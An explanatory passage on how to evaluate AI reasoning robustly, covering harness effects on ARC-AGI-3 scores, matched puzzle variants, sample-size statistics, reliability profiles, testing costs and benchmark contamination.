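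None of these results shows how accuracy changes with noise, abstraction or instance size. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can depend greatly on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts the solver in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores it partly on how few actions it needs compared with people.

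OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

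OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, with a Provider Adapter that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
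| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at max effort and about 80 points at low effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning.

Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, while the adapter shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize now reports both. The adapter score is better for judging only whether Astra can work out a game's rules, because the Standard harness also requires it to preserve its thinking in short notes. But deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage under the Standard conditions.

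The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

People found the problem with the harness by reading failed attempts, as Mitchell's sixth principle recommends. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 replays and reasoning traces. OpenAI says ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5 prompted it to investigate.

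### A combined test of one concept

The "monotonically increasing" puzzle can illustrate how to combine the tests. In the original, the solver sees two rows of four circles and picks the row that increases. Each kind of change has three levels.

| Change | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random colours | Identical triangles scattered along both rows | Triangles that grow along the wrong row |
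| Abstraction | Number of dots | Shade of grey | Pictures of one person from infancy to old age |
| Instance size | 8 items | 12 items | 24 items |

The question should name the feature to compare, so that the growing triangles mislead the solver without making the puzzle ambiguous. Each original puzzle should have a matched version at each level. Some versions should swap the rows, so that a solver can't pass by repeating its earlier answer.

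Each of the three tests has four levels, including the unchanged one, so testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions. A smaller design uses 14: the originals, the nine single changes, and four conditions that combine moderate changes (each of the three pairs, and all three together).

Crossed conditions show whether changes are worse together than separately. Suppose a model gets 96% of the originals right, 91% with moderate noise and 86% with 12 items. If the two changes each reduced accuracy by the same proportion when combined, it would score

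$$0.96 \times \frac{0.91}{0.96} \times \frac{0.86}{0.96} \approx 82\%.$$

A score of 60% would mean that triangles lower the score much more in long rows. The model might be losing its place among them, which a tester could check by asking it to copy out the row. Testing a second concept, such as symmetry, in the same formats would help show whether a drop is specific to increasing order.

People should take the same test as the AI system, with the same number of attempts and similar aids. The scoring rule also affects the human baseline. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. ARC Prize also derived its baseline for each level from the median number of actions taken by people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. Even a good baseline has limits. Sühr, Dorner and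 colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating success on human tests as evidence of human-like characteristics.

To measure contamination, the tester can generate a large pool of problems after the model's training cutoff, split it at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally hard. If later models do clearly better on the published half, exposure to those problems is the likely reason.

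### How many problems are enough

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% on the originals to 85% on one kind of variant. Since the problems come in matched pairs, the drop depends only on pairs with different results. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the model solves only the original, and $c$ the share in which it solves only the variant. The drop is $d = b - c$, and with $n$ independent pairs its standard error is approximately

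$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - d^2}{n}}.$$

If $b$ is 10% and $c$ is 5%, the results are:

| | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only the original | 10 | 100 |
| Solved only the variant | 5 | 50 |
| Drop | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard error | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.5 to 12.5 | 2.6 to 7.4 |

With 100 pairs, the model may not have got worse, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30% of the time even if the change made no difference. With 1,000 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 50 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries under the same assumption. A tester would need about 470 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size.

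If the 1,000 pairs came from only 20 templates, and the drops on pairs from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, the pairs would provide about as much information as 170 independent pairs. The confidence interval would then include zero again. Writing more templates is therefore better than generating more problems from each.

Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. If a tester compares 13 conditions with the originals and none truly differs, at least one will still appear significantly different about half the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. The tester should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or require stronger evidence for each.

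A model's answers also vary from run to run. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, takes only the problems a model solved before the change and reports the share it then fails. In the example, that is 10 out of 90, or 11%. But a model with a 90% chance of solving each problem, independently on every run, would fail about 10% of those problems even if nothing changed. Running the original problems twice would show how much of the failure rate comes from this variation.

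### Profiles and averages

These invented systems all have the same average score.

| | Original | Noise | Concept variation | Larger instances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 93% | 90% | 42% | 80% |
| System B | 95% | 92% | 41% | 92% | 80% |
| System C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

System A may understand the concept but make mistakes in long rows, so the next step is to let it run code. System B probably relies on something specific to the original form. System C makes more mistakes on the originals, but none of the changes affects it. The average would not show these differences, and it would also change if the tester added more conditions of one kind.

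Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a profile of 12 measures for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One measure is the consistency of results over repeated runs:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2,$$

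where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $t$. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest scores 1. One that completes every task half the time scores 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Because chance gains can't raise the score above 1 to offset chance losses, an agent unaffected by the change would average slightly below 1. They combine some measures into an overall score but leave out safety, since an average could hide rare, catastrophic failures.

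Profiles may also help predict results on new tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that uses a model's "ability profile" to do this.

### Cost, and training on the changes

With 1,000 problems in each of 14 conditions and five runs of each, the combined test needs 70,000 answers per model. All 64 conditions would need 320,000. That many answers is affordable for short questions about circles but not for long games, since Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098.

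A tester can save money by trying 100 problems in every condition and then focusing on the conditions with the largest apparent drops. The follow-up needs new problems, because the largest of several drops is usually partly due to chance. In *PotARCin*, five different uses of a rule exposed only slightly more failures than repeating one use, so the tester should also check whether extra conditions reveal more than extra runs before paying for many more of either.

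Human baselines are expensive too. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 per 90-minute session, or about $57,500 before bonuses if each person attended once. However, testers can reuse the baseline for every later model.

Once testers publish a set of changes, developers can train on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally reported a score on ARC-AGI-1's public test tasks. Anthropic later explained in a correction that the training data had included tasks from both the public training and test sets, and replaced the score with one from tasks it hadn't trained on.

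The tester should therefore keep some individual problems and some kinds of variation secret, and replace them after each round of testing. If the published variations use size, number and shade, the secret ones could use musical pitch or the ages of buildings.
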